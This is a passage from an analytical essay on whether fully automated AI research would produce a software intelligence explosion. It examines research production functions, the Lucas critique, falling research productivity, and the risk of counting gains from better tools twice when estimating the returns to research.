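This finding relies on inputs staying near their historical averages. Full automation would move research effort far from its average, which makes the exact values of the exponents more important. With a thousandfold increase in effort, a λ of 0.5 implies that progress becomes 32 times as fast, and a λ of 0.6 implies 63 times. An error of 0.1 in λ, which would barely matter in an ordinary year of hiring, therefore changes the forecast by a factor of two.

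Forecasters can often recover from a location shift by giving more weight to recent data, but after automation they might have little time. If A doubles every month, it would double 12 times while they collected a year of new observations.

### Three ways for the research equation to fail

A fitted research production function can fail after automation because a parameter changes value, because an input that used to be constant starts to vary, or because the equation has the wrong form outside the range of the data. Critics of the historical estimates often treat these as one problem, but each requires different evidence.

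In the case closest to Lucas's, the Jones equation still describes research, but AI researchers have a different λ or β from people, perhaps because identical systems duplicate more work. The remedy is to re-estimate the exponents from research done by AI systems, using the old values only as a starting point.

The equation can also fail with λ and β unchanged. Haavelmo distinguished between the influence a factor could have and the influence it had in a particular set of data. A factor that never varied leaves no trace in the record, even if it is very powerful. Human thinking speed is an example, since it was about the same in every year of the sample. Suppose the true equation is

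dA/dt = V^s · E^λ · A^(1−β)

where V is the speed at which each researcher thinks and s is its elasticity. While V is fixed, V^s is just a constant, and an analyst who leaves it out will still estimate λ and β correctly. If s is 0.5 and AI researchers think ten times as fast as people, progress will be about three times as fast as the fitted equation predicts.

If AI researchers also get faster as software improves, the threshold for acceleration moves. If their speed V is proportional to A^m and research effort grows in proportion to A, as it does after full automation, progress accelerates when λ + s·m is greater than β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, r is 0.83 and the standard forecast is that progress slows, but an s·m of only 0.2 would be enough for it to accelerate. No human data could reveal s, so estimating it requires an experiment that varies researchers' speed. Computing power for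 experiments poses the reverse problem, because it grew throughout the sample and would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion.

Finally, the equation may have the wrong shape. A power law such as E^λ has no upper limit, but a curve that levels off can look very similar over the observed range. The table compares E^0.5 with the levelling-off curve 4.16·E/(E + 1,581), and the two agree at 500 and 5,000 researchers. Both columns show the speed of progress relative to a field with 500 researchers, with A held fixed.

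| Researchers | Power law | Levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,500 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 5,000,000 | 100 | 4.2 |

Between 500 and 5,000 researchers, the curves never differ by more than 17 percent, and the data on AI research are much too noisy to tell them apart. At five million researchers, one curve predicts progress 24 times as fast as the other. Better estimates from the old range would not help much in choosing between them. That would require observations at much larger scales, or a physical reason to prefer one shape.

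Ho and Whitfill warn of this kind of failure when they say that forecasters are applying the Jones equation far beyond the conditions in which anyone has observed it. The equation has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress almost immediately. They point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time. This is a strong objection to forecasts of what millions of AI researchers would achieve in their first weeks, but a weaker one to the claim that r is above 1, which concerns the balance between effort and difficulty over a longer period.

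### Changed expectations and changed workers

The analogy with Lucas is loose in one important respect. In his examples, the same people behave differently because their expectations change. When AI systems replace human researchers, nobody's expectations need to change, because a different kind of worker is doing the research.

Lucas noted that parameters can drift for reasons other than changing expectations. He gave the example of production functions, which shift as technology changes, and suggested that a random walk probably describes those shifts well. The research production function is also a production function, so the automation of research is arguably a case his theory was not meant to explain. Haavelmo's idea of autonomy fits automation better because it covers any change in the mechanism.

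The AI problem is harder than the one Lucas faced because he had a theory of how the parameters would change. In his model, the constant in the Phillips curve moves in step with expected inflation, and the slope falls by an amount we can calculate from the two variances. No comparable theory predicts λ or β from the design of an AI system. Without one, the critique implies that r might change, but not whether it would rise or fall. That justifies widening the range of forecasts in both directions, but it doesn't justify expecting a fizzle.

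Lucas's proposed remedy does apply to AI research. He suggested treating the behavioural parameters as functions of the policy regime and estimating those functions from past changes in regime. The equivalent here would be to estimate how λ and β vary with the share of research work that AI systems do. Years of partial automation could supply the necessary variation, provided that companies record which work AI systems did and which people did.

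Lucas's own mechanism may also operate at AI companies, because managers decide what to research based on what they expect to be cheap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers have favoured algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing.

### The single index of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues give the clearest statement of the invariance assumption in current models. They combine human researchers, the computing that runs AI researchers, and the computing for experiments into a single index of research effort, which is the only input to algorithmic progress apart from A. They say explicitly that this assumes every input interacts with existing technology in the same way. The assumption lets them use historical data on human researchers to predict the effects of AI labour.

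In symbols, the model is

dA/dt = f(E, A), with E = E(people, AI researchers, experiment compute)

Two companies with the same values of A and E make the same progress, even if one employs only people and the other uses only machines. Because λ and β describe the effect of the index as a whole, the values estimated from the human record also apply to AI labour.

The index still allows AI systems to contribute more to research effort as they improve, and Cunningham and colleagues think this contribution has been rising. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. But the rate at which AI labour can replace human labour must not depend on A. If ten copies of a given AI system can do the work of one person today, they must still be able to do so when A is a hundred times higher.

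This could easily be false. AI agents might be good at finding small optimisations and poor at inventing new designs, and the small optimisations might run out first. In that case, ten agents might match one person now, but it might take a hundred later. In the Jones equation, people might have a β of 0.6 and agents a β of 1.2. With λ at 0.9 for both, r would be 1.5 for people and 0.75 for agents. A single index can't represent this difference because it allows only one β.

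The simpler formula E = kA rests on the same assumption, though less visibly, since it puts AI researchers into an equation whose exponents were estimated from human research. The assumption is defensible as a first step, because without it the historical data would have no bearing on automated research and there would be almost nothing to use instead. But its main justification is convenience, and it can't be tested with the data used to estimate r.

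Cunningham and colleagues also calculate the returns to research from growth rates. This method requires balanced growth, which they don't expect to continue if AI progress begins to accelerate.

### How long the old estimates might last

Some forecasters defend using the historical estimates only to judge whether an intelligence explosion would start. They concede that research late in an explosion may look nothing like human research, but they expect early AI labour to resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage it. If the returns to human research are too low for progress to feed on itself, the first round of automation probably won't set off an acceleration.

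Sceptics answer that acceleration might depend on something that people have never been able to increase, such as the ability to learn from very few experiments. We could not then learn its effects from the human record. Even if the first fully capable AI researchers did not set off an explosion, a later system still might. This objection is another case of the constant input problem. It can't be dismissed, but it is very hard to test because it relies on an unidentified factor.

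The early-phase argument is more persuasive about r than about speed. The first AI researchers may think much like people, but if companies can run millions of them, the scale of the effort will be unprecedented from the start. The argument also assumes that parameters change gradually. Lucas noted that forecasts based on Phillips curves were roughly right for the first phase of the inflation of his time but missed the later shift in the curve. He warned against relying on such a delay, because some policies change behaviour at once.

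Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation gives a rough idea of how much a grace period would matter. The first three of its nine doublings of A take about ten and a half months. If the historical exponents held for only those three doublings, they would cover about 60 percent of the 17 months, but only an eightfold improvement in A out of a total of about 500-fold.

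## Whether ideas get harder to find for AI researchers or only for human ones

The difficulty exponent, β, describes how quickly progress got harder for people. If the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, AI researchers will face it too. But some of it may come from human limits, such as each generation having to learn its field from scratch, and that part might disappear when AI systems do the work.

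### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that progress gets harder is an economic study of computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of each technology with the effort behind it. (The Jones here is Charles Jones, who devised the Jones equation.) They defined

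research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

where the effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. When λ is 1, the Jones equation makes this ratio proportional to A^(−β). Research productivity therefore falls as technology advances whenever β is above zero.

The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's figures show that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 42.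 Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found a similar decline, according to the blog Nintil.

Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because acceleration after full automation requires β to be below λ. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year, and dividing the 35 percent annual improvement in chips by that rate gives an r of about 5. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold depending on the crop, which implies an r of 0.2 to 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both fields, but r is far above the threshold of 1 for chips and far below it for crops.

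### The dispute over measurement

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable agreement among economists on what these data show. They disagree mostly about whether "harder" should refer to percentage gains or absolute ones. Suppose a fixed team of breeders raises wheat yields by one bushel per acre every year. That is a 2 percent gain when the yield is 50 bushels and a 1 percent gain when it is 100. Bloom and colleagues would say that research productivity has halved, while a critic could reply that the breeders are achieving as much as before.

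In the Jones equation, β is 1 in the critic's case. Progress in automated AI research is best measured in percentages because the size of the AI workforce is proportional to A. When β is 1, r equals λ, so progress would slow if λ were 0.6, even though ideas never got harder to find in the critic's sense.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, raise a more substantial objection. Bloom and colleagues assume that research pays off at once and that its benefits last forever. In agriculture it can take decades for a discovery to reach most farms, and pests and changing weather then wear the gains away. Alston and Pardey prefer a model in which productivity depends on a stock of useful knowledge, K:

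productivity = b · K^e

Research adds to the stock of knowledge, K, and obsolescence removes some of it each year. If 15 percent becomes obsolete annually, adding 15 units a year can sustain a stock of at most 100 units. At that point K stops growing, even though each researcher contributes as much as before.

The objection is good, but it changes the interpretation of the data more than it changes r. Alston and Pardey observe that when research grows at a constant rate, K grows at the same rate. Productivity then grows e times as fast as research, so e equals r. Delays also don't matter much when growth is steady, because research effort was growing at the same rate five years ago as it is today.

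Their own evidence comes from American wheat breeding. The number of scientists stayed at around 200 from 1970 onwards, but the number of new varieties that farmers adopted each year rose from 20–30 in the 1990s to about 70 by the mid-2010s. Farmers also replaced varieties sooner, and the average age of the varieties in their fields fell from 36 years in 1919 to 9 in 2019. Yet yields kept growing linearly. Breeders may have been making smaller improvements, or replacing varieties faster to keep up with evolving diseases, and a count of varieties can't show which.

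Studies of patents have a similar weakness. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed patenting by all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had increased, while the part of firms' growth that patents didn't explain had declined. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes a 2025 version of the study, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk blames the decline in growth on markets, in which better firms gain customers from worse ones less readily than they used to.

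Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer a different explanation in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, based on data on US manufacturers. They find that the returns to an extra dollar of research have roughly doubled since the 1970s, and infer that firms' products now go out of date faster because rivals' research has also become more effective.

Neither explanation applies much to AI software. A better method raises algorithmic efficiency whether or not its inventor profits. A rival's method can drive a product off the market without making anyone's software less efficient. Training methods also don't stop working over time, as a crop's resistance can when a fungus evolves. The economy-wide dispute is therefore a reason not to take β from national productivity statistics, but it does little to discredit estimates that measure software directly.

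### Difficulty in the problems and in the searcher

Research might become harder as a field advances for two different reasons. Researchers may take the best ideas first and leave worse ones, or the remaining ideas may be as good as ever but people have to learn more before they can find them.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, developed the latter explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). People are born knowing nothing, so as knowledge accumulates, new researchers must study for longer or learn a narrower field. Longer study leaves fewer years for research, and narrower specialists need larger teams to cover the same ground. Jones found that, over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams.

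The blog post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* reports that Clancy finds fairly strong support for these trends in the literature, although the patent evidence on age is mixed. The post looks for the same signs in AI, using team sizes and the number of earlier papers that each paper cites. These measures are suggestive at best, since AI papers could have more authors because experiments have grown, and longer reference lists could result only from better search engines.

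The burden of knowledge should be much lighter for AI systems than for people. A company trains a model once and then copies it, so one training run can supply the knowledge of a million AI researchers. One model can also know several specialities, so it needs less teamwork than people do. It still has to learn about findings made after its training, either from text that every copy reads or through further training.

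AI systems still need an education of their own, in the form of training. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper from Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tested a version of their model in which training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up. Developers therefore use some of their efficiency gains to train systems faster rather than to make them better. If the pace of progress would otherwise double after five doublings of software, in this version it doubles after six. The change hardly affected their results.

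The source of the difficulty could determine whether automated research slows down or accelerates. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the returns to research (r) are 0.75, and progress slows down. But if half of β comes from the burden of knowledge and vanishes for AI researchers, β falls to 0.4, r rises to 1.5, and progress accelerates. Losing a quarter of β would be enough to prevent the slowdown, because β would then be 0.6 and r would be 1.

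Cunningham and colleagues' figure of a 700-fold rise in A between 2019 and 2026 allows a rough check on whether half of β in AI research could come from the burden of knowledge. If the burden contributed 0.4 to β, it alone would have made a team of fixed size progress about 14 times (700^0.4) more slowly by the end of those seven years. That is very hard to believe of a field in which people fresh out of university still make important contributions. A contribution of 0.2, a quarter of β, would be enough for its removal to raise r to 1, but it implies a slowdown of nearly four times, which also seems high. A contribution of 0.1 implies a slowdown of about two times, which is easier to accept, but removing it would raise r only from 0.75 to 0.86.

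The burden of knowledge may well explain more of the difficulty in medicine or physics, where students spend a decade reaching the frontier and it moves more slowly. In AI, the frontier has moved too fast for lengthening education to explain much of β. This check relies on one measure of A, and it doesn't rule out other human limits, such as limited working memory, which becomes a serious handicap when systems are complicated enough. It also applies to the measured β, which better research tools may already have lowered.

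### A change of level and a change of slope

AI researchers could also be better than people at finding ideas of any given difficulty, without any change in β. The constant θ in the Jones equation can stand for this ability.

If AI systems notice things that people overlook, θ rises and growth jumps at once, but each further gain in A still makes the next one harder by the same proportion as before. A fall in β would reduce that proportion.

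The table shows how many days each successive doubling of A takes after full automation, with λ at 0.6. In the column for no change, β is 0.8 and the first doubling takes 30 days. The next column multiplies θ by four, and the last keeps the original θ but halves β to 0.4.

| Doubling of A | No change | θ four times as high | β halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Sixth | 60 | 15 | 15 |
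| Eleventh | 120 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Sixteenth | 240 | 60 | 3.8 |
| First ten together | 605 | 151 | 174 |
| First fifteen together | 1,412 | 353 | 203 |

With θ four times as high, progress is very fast in the first month and slows from then on. By the eleventh doubling, when A is about a thousand times higher, progress is back to its original pace. With β halved, progress doesn't jump at first, but it keeps speeding up. The first ten doublings take about five months in one case and a little under six in the other, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart from the total time alone. The lengths of the individual doublings would distinguish them, because doublings get longer with the higher θ and shorter with the lower β.

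The two changes could easily happen together. AI researchers who escape the burden of knowledge would avoid both its future growth, which lowers β, and the burden already built up by the time they took over, which raises θ.

There might also be a backlog of good ideas that people could have found but didn't, perhaps because the ideas combined fields that nobody had studied together. AI researchers working through this backlog would produce a burst of progress that ended when it ran out. A multiple of θ estimated during the burst would be too high for the years that followed.

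### Search over combinations of ideas

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) proposes that new ideas come from combining old ones, as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. A hundred ideas form 4,950 possible pairs, and two hundred form 19,900, so the pool of possibilities grows faster than the stock of ideas. Researchers therefore never run out of combinations to try, whereas the usual picture of low-hanging fruit assumes a fixed stock of ideas that they use up. In Weitzman's account, the capacity to work out which combinations are useful eventually limits growth.

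If Weitzman is right that progress is limited by researchers' capacity to develop ideas, millions of AI researchers would relieve that shortage. But a bigger pool of possible combinations doesn't guarantee a low β. If useful combinations make up a smaller share of the pool as it grows, researchers have to test more combinations for each success, and ideas get harder to find even though the supply of combinations is unlimited. The histories of chips and crops suggest that something like this happens.

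AI might reduce the number of tests by predicting which combinations will work. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model a researcher who chooses which of N components to include in a design. There are 2^N possible designs, more than a billion when N is 30. A predictive model, which may be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, assigns each design a probability of success. The researcher tests designs starting with the most probable, and stops at the first success or when the expected benefit of another test falls below its cost. The paper describes conditions under which better predictions make success more likely and the search shorter.

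If 10 of 1,000 candidate designs work, finding one by testing them in random order takes 91 tests on average. If an AI system can put eight of the ten into a shortlist of 100, testing the shortlist in random order takes about 11, which is a large change in level.

Agrawal and colleagues end the search at the first success, but suppose the researcher continues. Of the 100 designs on the shortlist, 8 work. Of the remaining 900, 2 work, or about 0.2 percent. A researcher testing designs at random would have an average success rate of 1 percent throughout. In a fixed space of designs, better prediction can therefore make the success rate fall faster as well as start higher, because it finds the good designs sooner and leaves fewer among the rest. AI agents that quickly exhaust the easy optimisations in a program would show this pattern.

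The argument weakens if AI researchers keep opening up new spaces to search. Agrawal and colleagues limit their model to fixed spaces, such as molecules or lines of code, because they think this describes current uses of AI in science better than open-ended combination of ideas. They add that a model in which ideas are combined might suit AI with truly human-like general intelligence, which is roughly what forecasts of full automation assume. They also warn that better predictions may achieve little without more capacity for testing, which in AI research means computing power for experiments.

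### AI's successes on hard scientific problems

AI systems have already helped with problems that people found very hard. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues called it the most celebrated use of AI for scientific discovery. They count protein structure among the problems for which scientists lack the kind of predictive theory that physics supplied in the past.

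A success like this is evidence that how hard ideas are to find depends partly on who is searching, so forecasters shouldn't assume that θ is the same for AI as for people.

But a burst of discoveries is much weaker evidence about β, because it could come from a lower β, a higher θ or a backlog of overlooked ideas. We rarely hear about the problems AI tries and fails to solve, so the published results don't show how quickly its success rate falls as problems get harder. To measure β, someone would have to give one fixed model a long series of problems, each building on the last, and record how much compute each solution took.

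### Limits that apply to any researcher

Producing the work of a human expert must require some minimum amount of computing, and as software approaches that minimum, further efficiency gains become impossible for human and AI researchers alike.

Davidson and Houlden try to include this in their forecast. They estimate that when AI first automates AI research, software will still have room for 6 to 16 tenfold gains in efficiency. They start from the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore provide four tenfold gains, give or take two. They add another 4 to 10 because AI could learn more efficiently than people do, for example through better teaching material and learning rules that nerve cells can't implement. They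 admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

Their model makes r fall by a fixed amount with every tenfold gain in software efficiency, reaching zero at the limit. Their median starting value is 1.2, which already includes a discount for computing power that no longer grows. With 11 tenfold gains to go, r drops by about 0.11 each time and falls below 1 when software is roughly 70 times more efficient than at the start. Even before that, progress accelerates only slightly, with each doubling taking about 97 percent as long as the last. Most of the speed in that scenario comes from the initial boost when AI takes over.

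In general, progress accelerates for the first 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, where r is the starting value and distance is measured in tenfold gains. The table shows how many tenfold gains come before progress begins to slow.

| Starting r | Limit 6 tenfold gains away | 11 away | 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

A modest increase in the initial r can lengthen the accelerating phase more than a large increase in the distance to the limit. Raising r from 1.2 to 1.5 doubles the phase's length, while moving the limit from 11 to 16 tenfold gains away extends it by less than half. So if AI researchers do escape part of the human β, that advantage still matters, even though the limit eventually ends it.

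The steady decline in r is an assumption that Davidson and Houlden say could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen far from the limit if further gains required enormous experiments that nobody could afford, or they might not worsen until the last tenfold gain. In the second case, with r at 1.2 and the limit 11 tenfold gains away, progress would accelerate through the first 10, a ten-billion-fold improvement instead of the 70-fold one under a steady decline.

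Estimates of r from human research are too imprecise to show which of these is closer to the truth. Davidson and Houlden assume, when estimating their starting value, that r falls by 0.17 per tenfold gain before full automation. At that rate, r would have fallen by about 0.5 during the 700-fold improvement since 2019. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, a range four times the size of that drop.

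## Gains from better research tools already inside the historical estimates

The researchers whose progress the historical estimates measure kept getting better tools. Early neural-network researchers derived by hand the formulas for how each weight in a network should change during training. Automatic differentiation let software derive those formulas from the program itself, and machine-learning libraries reduced the work to a few lines of code. Compilers made the resulting programs faster, automated tuning replaced some of the trial and error in choosing settings, and code completion began to write parts of the programs. A researcher in 2024 could try more ideas in a week than one in 2012. An analyst who counts only researchers will miss this gain and underestimate how quickly ideas were getting harder to find.

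Historical estimates of the returns to research already include gains from better tools. AI researchers are, in one sense, the next tool, so a forecaster who adds them to the fitted equation may count the feedback from better tools twice.

### What a head count leaves out

Suppose better software multiplies each researcher's output by A^θ. (This θ, the tool exponent, has nothing to do with the constant of the same letter in earlier equations, which drops out here.) With L researchers, the Jones equation becomes

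dA/dt = (L · A^θ)^λ · A^(1−β)

Collecting the powers of A gives

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−(β−λθ))

This equation has the same form as the original, with L as the research effort, so a fit that measures effort only by the number of researchers recovers β − λθ instead of β. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the fitted difficulty exponent is 0.5, and the measured r is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Without the gains from better tools, r would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

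The estimate of 1.2 is correct for human research. Doubling cumulative human effort produced 1.2 doublings of A in the long run, partly because the extra progress improved everyone's tools.

After full automation, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. If better tools continue to multiply each researcher's output by A^θ, effort is kA · A^θ and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ+λθ−β), or A^0.1. Progress then accelerates, and 1.2 is the right figure. But the growing AI workforce may itself be the form that better tools now take. In that case effort is only kA and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.2), so progress slows and 0.75 is the right figure. A forecaster who used 1.2 would wrongly predict acceleration.

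The correction has a simple general form:

1 / (r without tool gains) = 1 / (measured r) + θ

It doesn't contain λ, which helps because λ is so poorly known. It does require θ, for which there is little direct evidence, but the 700-fold rise in A between 2019 and 2026 allows a rough check. If θ were 0.5, better tools would have made each researcher about 26 times as productive over those seven years (the square root of 700), which is very hard to believe. A twofold productivity gain implies a θ of about 0.11, and a fourfold gain implies about 0.21.

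The table applies the correction to Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for language models and computer vision. Efficiency in vision doubles every nine months, so it would rise by a similar factor in seven years.

| Tool gain per researcher over seven years | θ | Language models | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Twofold | 0.11 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Fourfold | 0.21 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
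| 26-fold | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Assuming plausible tool gains, correcting for double counting lowers r by roughly a tenth to a third. This is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, but it could easily push a field just above the threshold below it, as it does for vision in the fourfold case.

### Which gains would survive automation

Tools have helped researchers partly by taking over tasks and partly by making the remaining work faster. Tadepalli makes a similar distinction for AI. In his model, "capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is its research output per unit of computing on those tasks. Once AI can do every task, that share can't rise, so any part of θ that came from tools taking over tasks ends at full automation, or at least becomes indistinguishable from AI labour.

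Code completion is the clearest example, because an AI agent that writes the whole program gains nothing from a second system that suggests the next line. But a faster compiler, a better simulator, or a library that makes fuller use of each chip saves time whether a human or an AI wrote the code. Automatic differentiation is a third case, because it was mostly a single large step rather than a source of continuing growth.

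Many of the tools also came from the wider software industry and would have improved even if AI had made no progress. When A grows steadily, improvement that depends on time looks the same in the data as improvement that depends on A. After automation, the two would differ. If outside tools improve by 10 percent a year while A doubles every month, they will add almost nothing to the feedback loop.

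The right figure probably lies between the two extremes. In the example with θ = 0.5, progress accelerates only if more than two-thirds of the tool gains remain. If the first doubling of A takes 30 days, ten doublings take 224 days when all the gains remain, 300 when two-thirds do, and 605 when none do.

Researchers could narrow this down by giving one fixed AI system the same research problems with 2016 tools and with current ones, under the same computing budget, and doing the same with a group of people. If new tools raise the AI system's output by the same proportion as people's, the gains carry over. If they barely help it, the system was already doing for itself what the tools did for people. The experiment would need several generations of tools, because a single comparison can't separate a one-off jump from a continuing trend. It would also need a record of where the tools came from,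 to show whether they depended on AI progress.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measurements to distinguish AI progress that amplifies itself from progress that is fast for other reasons. They include how strong the feedback is, how well improvements carry over to successor systems, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Carry-over matters most here, because a forecast of automated research should leave out tools that help this year's researchers but not next year's AI systems.

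The same model shows that improvements shared between organisations can make the whole research community self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. For example, many competing companies use the same machine-learning libraries. A company's own records could therefore understate the feedback from tools, because some of its gains return through other people's work.

### Hanson's argument from steady growth

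In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He argued that people have long used tools to make better tools, and that this has produced fairly steady economic growth, with many inventors and firms each contributing a small amount.

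One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built interactive computer systems in the 1960s partly so that his own team could use them to build better ones. Engelbart's ideas, including the computer mouse, spread around the world, but his team did not get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson accepted that growth had sped up sharply with farming and again with industry, and he thought machine intelligence might cause another such jump. But he objected to treating self-improving tools as something new that would put one project far ahead.

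Cunningham and colleagues agree that AI has long had feedback loops, which they consider a feature of most technologies. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips.

The usual reply is that earlier tools still left part of the research to people, and Yudkowsky stressed that human brains stayed the same as the tools improved. If a fifth of a project's time goes to work that only people can do, better tools for the rest can make the project at most five times faster, a limit that full automation removes.

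The equations support the reply. With a fixed human workforce, growth fades as long as λθ is below β, however good the tools are. If the workforce grows steadily, the Jones equation predicts that A does too, at the measured r times the workforce's growth rate, even when tools improve tools. Past steady growth therefore shows that the feedback from tools was too weak to overcome rising difficulty by itself, but it doesn't show what would happen if the workforce also grew in proportion to A.

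Cunningham and colleagues separate these two effects. In their "self-feedback loop", existing algorithms influence new discoveries. In their "core feedback loop", better algorithms make AI more capable, which leads to further discoveries. Progress accelerates if the combined strength of the loops exceeds 1. In the running example, the self-feedback loop has a strength of 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, of which the tools contribute 0.3. The core loop adds 0.6, for a total of 1.1. If the 0.3 is an early form of the core loop, it should be counted only once, and the total is 0.8.

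Strong returns to research can coexist with steady growth, as they did in chips. Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 5 for a period when chip designers' tools were improving along with the chips. With an r that high, progress would have run away if the number of designers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip. But companies had to hire people, so research effort grew far more slowly than chip density.

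Hanson's comparison works better for partial automation. As long as some research tasks need people, AI is a tool like earlier ones, and their record is a reasonable guide to its effects. His argument is also a good reason not to treat AI's help with research as entirely new, since part of it replaces help that researchers were already getting.

### Whether the trend already includes AI's help

A similar disagreement arose on an online forum after Greenblatt and Mallen discussed a software-only singularity, their name for a software intelligence explosion. One reader replied that AI had progressed by expanding hardware, improving algorithms and raising spending at the same time. The reader argued that algorithms had always improved faster than companies could expand hardware production, so the historical trend already reflected that advantage, and saw no reason for algorithms to increase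 their lead. The reader also anticipated the reply that AI had contributed to AI research for only the past year or so, too short a time to have shaped the long-run trend.

Ryan Greenblatt answered by estimating the returns from growth rates. He put algorithmic progress at 3 to 4 times a year, growth in computing at 4 times, and growth in human labour at 1.6 times after allowing for falling average quality and duplicated work. He guessed that labour had a weight of 0.6 in research and computing 0.4. He later accepted another reader's correction to his calculation. With algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year, the corrected r is 1.5 when labour and computing grow together, and 0.9, just below the threshold, when only labour grows. With algorithmic progress at 4 times a year, r is 0.99 when only labour grows.

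The calculation is a partial answer to the objection. In the historical data, labour grew by a factor of 1.6 a year because companies hired people. After automation, it would grow in proportion to A, a change that no past trend includes. The steadiness of the past trend doesn't show whether this change would produce acceleration, which depends on r.

The objection still applies to tools, because Greenblatt's factor of 1.6 covers only people. Any rise in output per person from better tools therefore ends up in the estimate of r. If tools had made each researcher 20 percent more productive every year, the 0.9 would fall to about 0.8. Greenblatt initially put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50 percent, then raised it to about 60 percent after considering what smarter AI would add. Neither figure includes an explicit deduction for tools.

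### Spillovers and automation in a network of sectors

Davidson and colleagues separate tools from AI labour more systematically. They model several research sectors, such as software and hardware, connected in what they call an innovation network. Progress in one sector can create a spillover that makes researchers in another more productive without replacing them, as when faster chips let software researchers run more tests. In contrast, automation has AI perform tasks that people used to perform, so the supply of research labour comes to depend on AI progress.

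Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a general test for this, using a matrix that shows, for every pair of stocks such as algorithms and computing hardware, the percentage by which one percent more of the first speeds up production of the second. Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the stocks reinforce one another when they grow in the most self-reinforcing proportions.

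A simple version with only software and its research tools shows what this means for double counting. Let f be the share of software research tasks that AI performs, and suppose each task has a fixed weight in total effort. Progress accelerates if

λf + λθ > β

The first term is the feedback through AI labour, and the second is the spillover from tools. With the earlier numbers, the condition becomes 0.6f + 0.3 > 0.8, so AI has to perform more than five-sixths of the tasks. Without the spillover, even full automation would not be enough.

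If a forecaster takes the fitted difficulty exponent of 0.5 from a head count and adds the tool spillover as a separate term, the condition becomes 0.6f + 0.3 > 0.5, and automating just over a third of the tasks appears to be enough. This counts the spillover twice. The mistake is easy to make because most published estimates compare progress in one sector with research effort in that sector alone, so any help from better tools elsewhere has already lowered the measured β. A forecaster who wants to model a spillover explicitly has to raise β first.

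*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, bases its estimates of diminishing returns on Bloom and colleagues' data and on a study of language models. It finds that explosive growth requires AI to automate only 13 percent of tasks in every sector. It also finds that automating a hardware research task contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because returns diminish much more slowly in hardware.

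The 13 percent threshold concerns tasks that workers still perform, and the calculation starts from labour's present share of the economy, which already reflects earlier automation. History therefore does not refute the threshold, even though machines have taken over far more than 13 percent of the work that people did in 1800 and growth has not exploded. The calculation also assumes that extra output can be reinvested in more computing, so the threshold does not apply to a software intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

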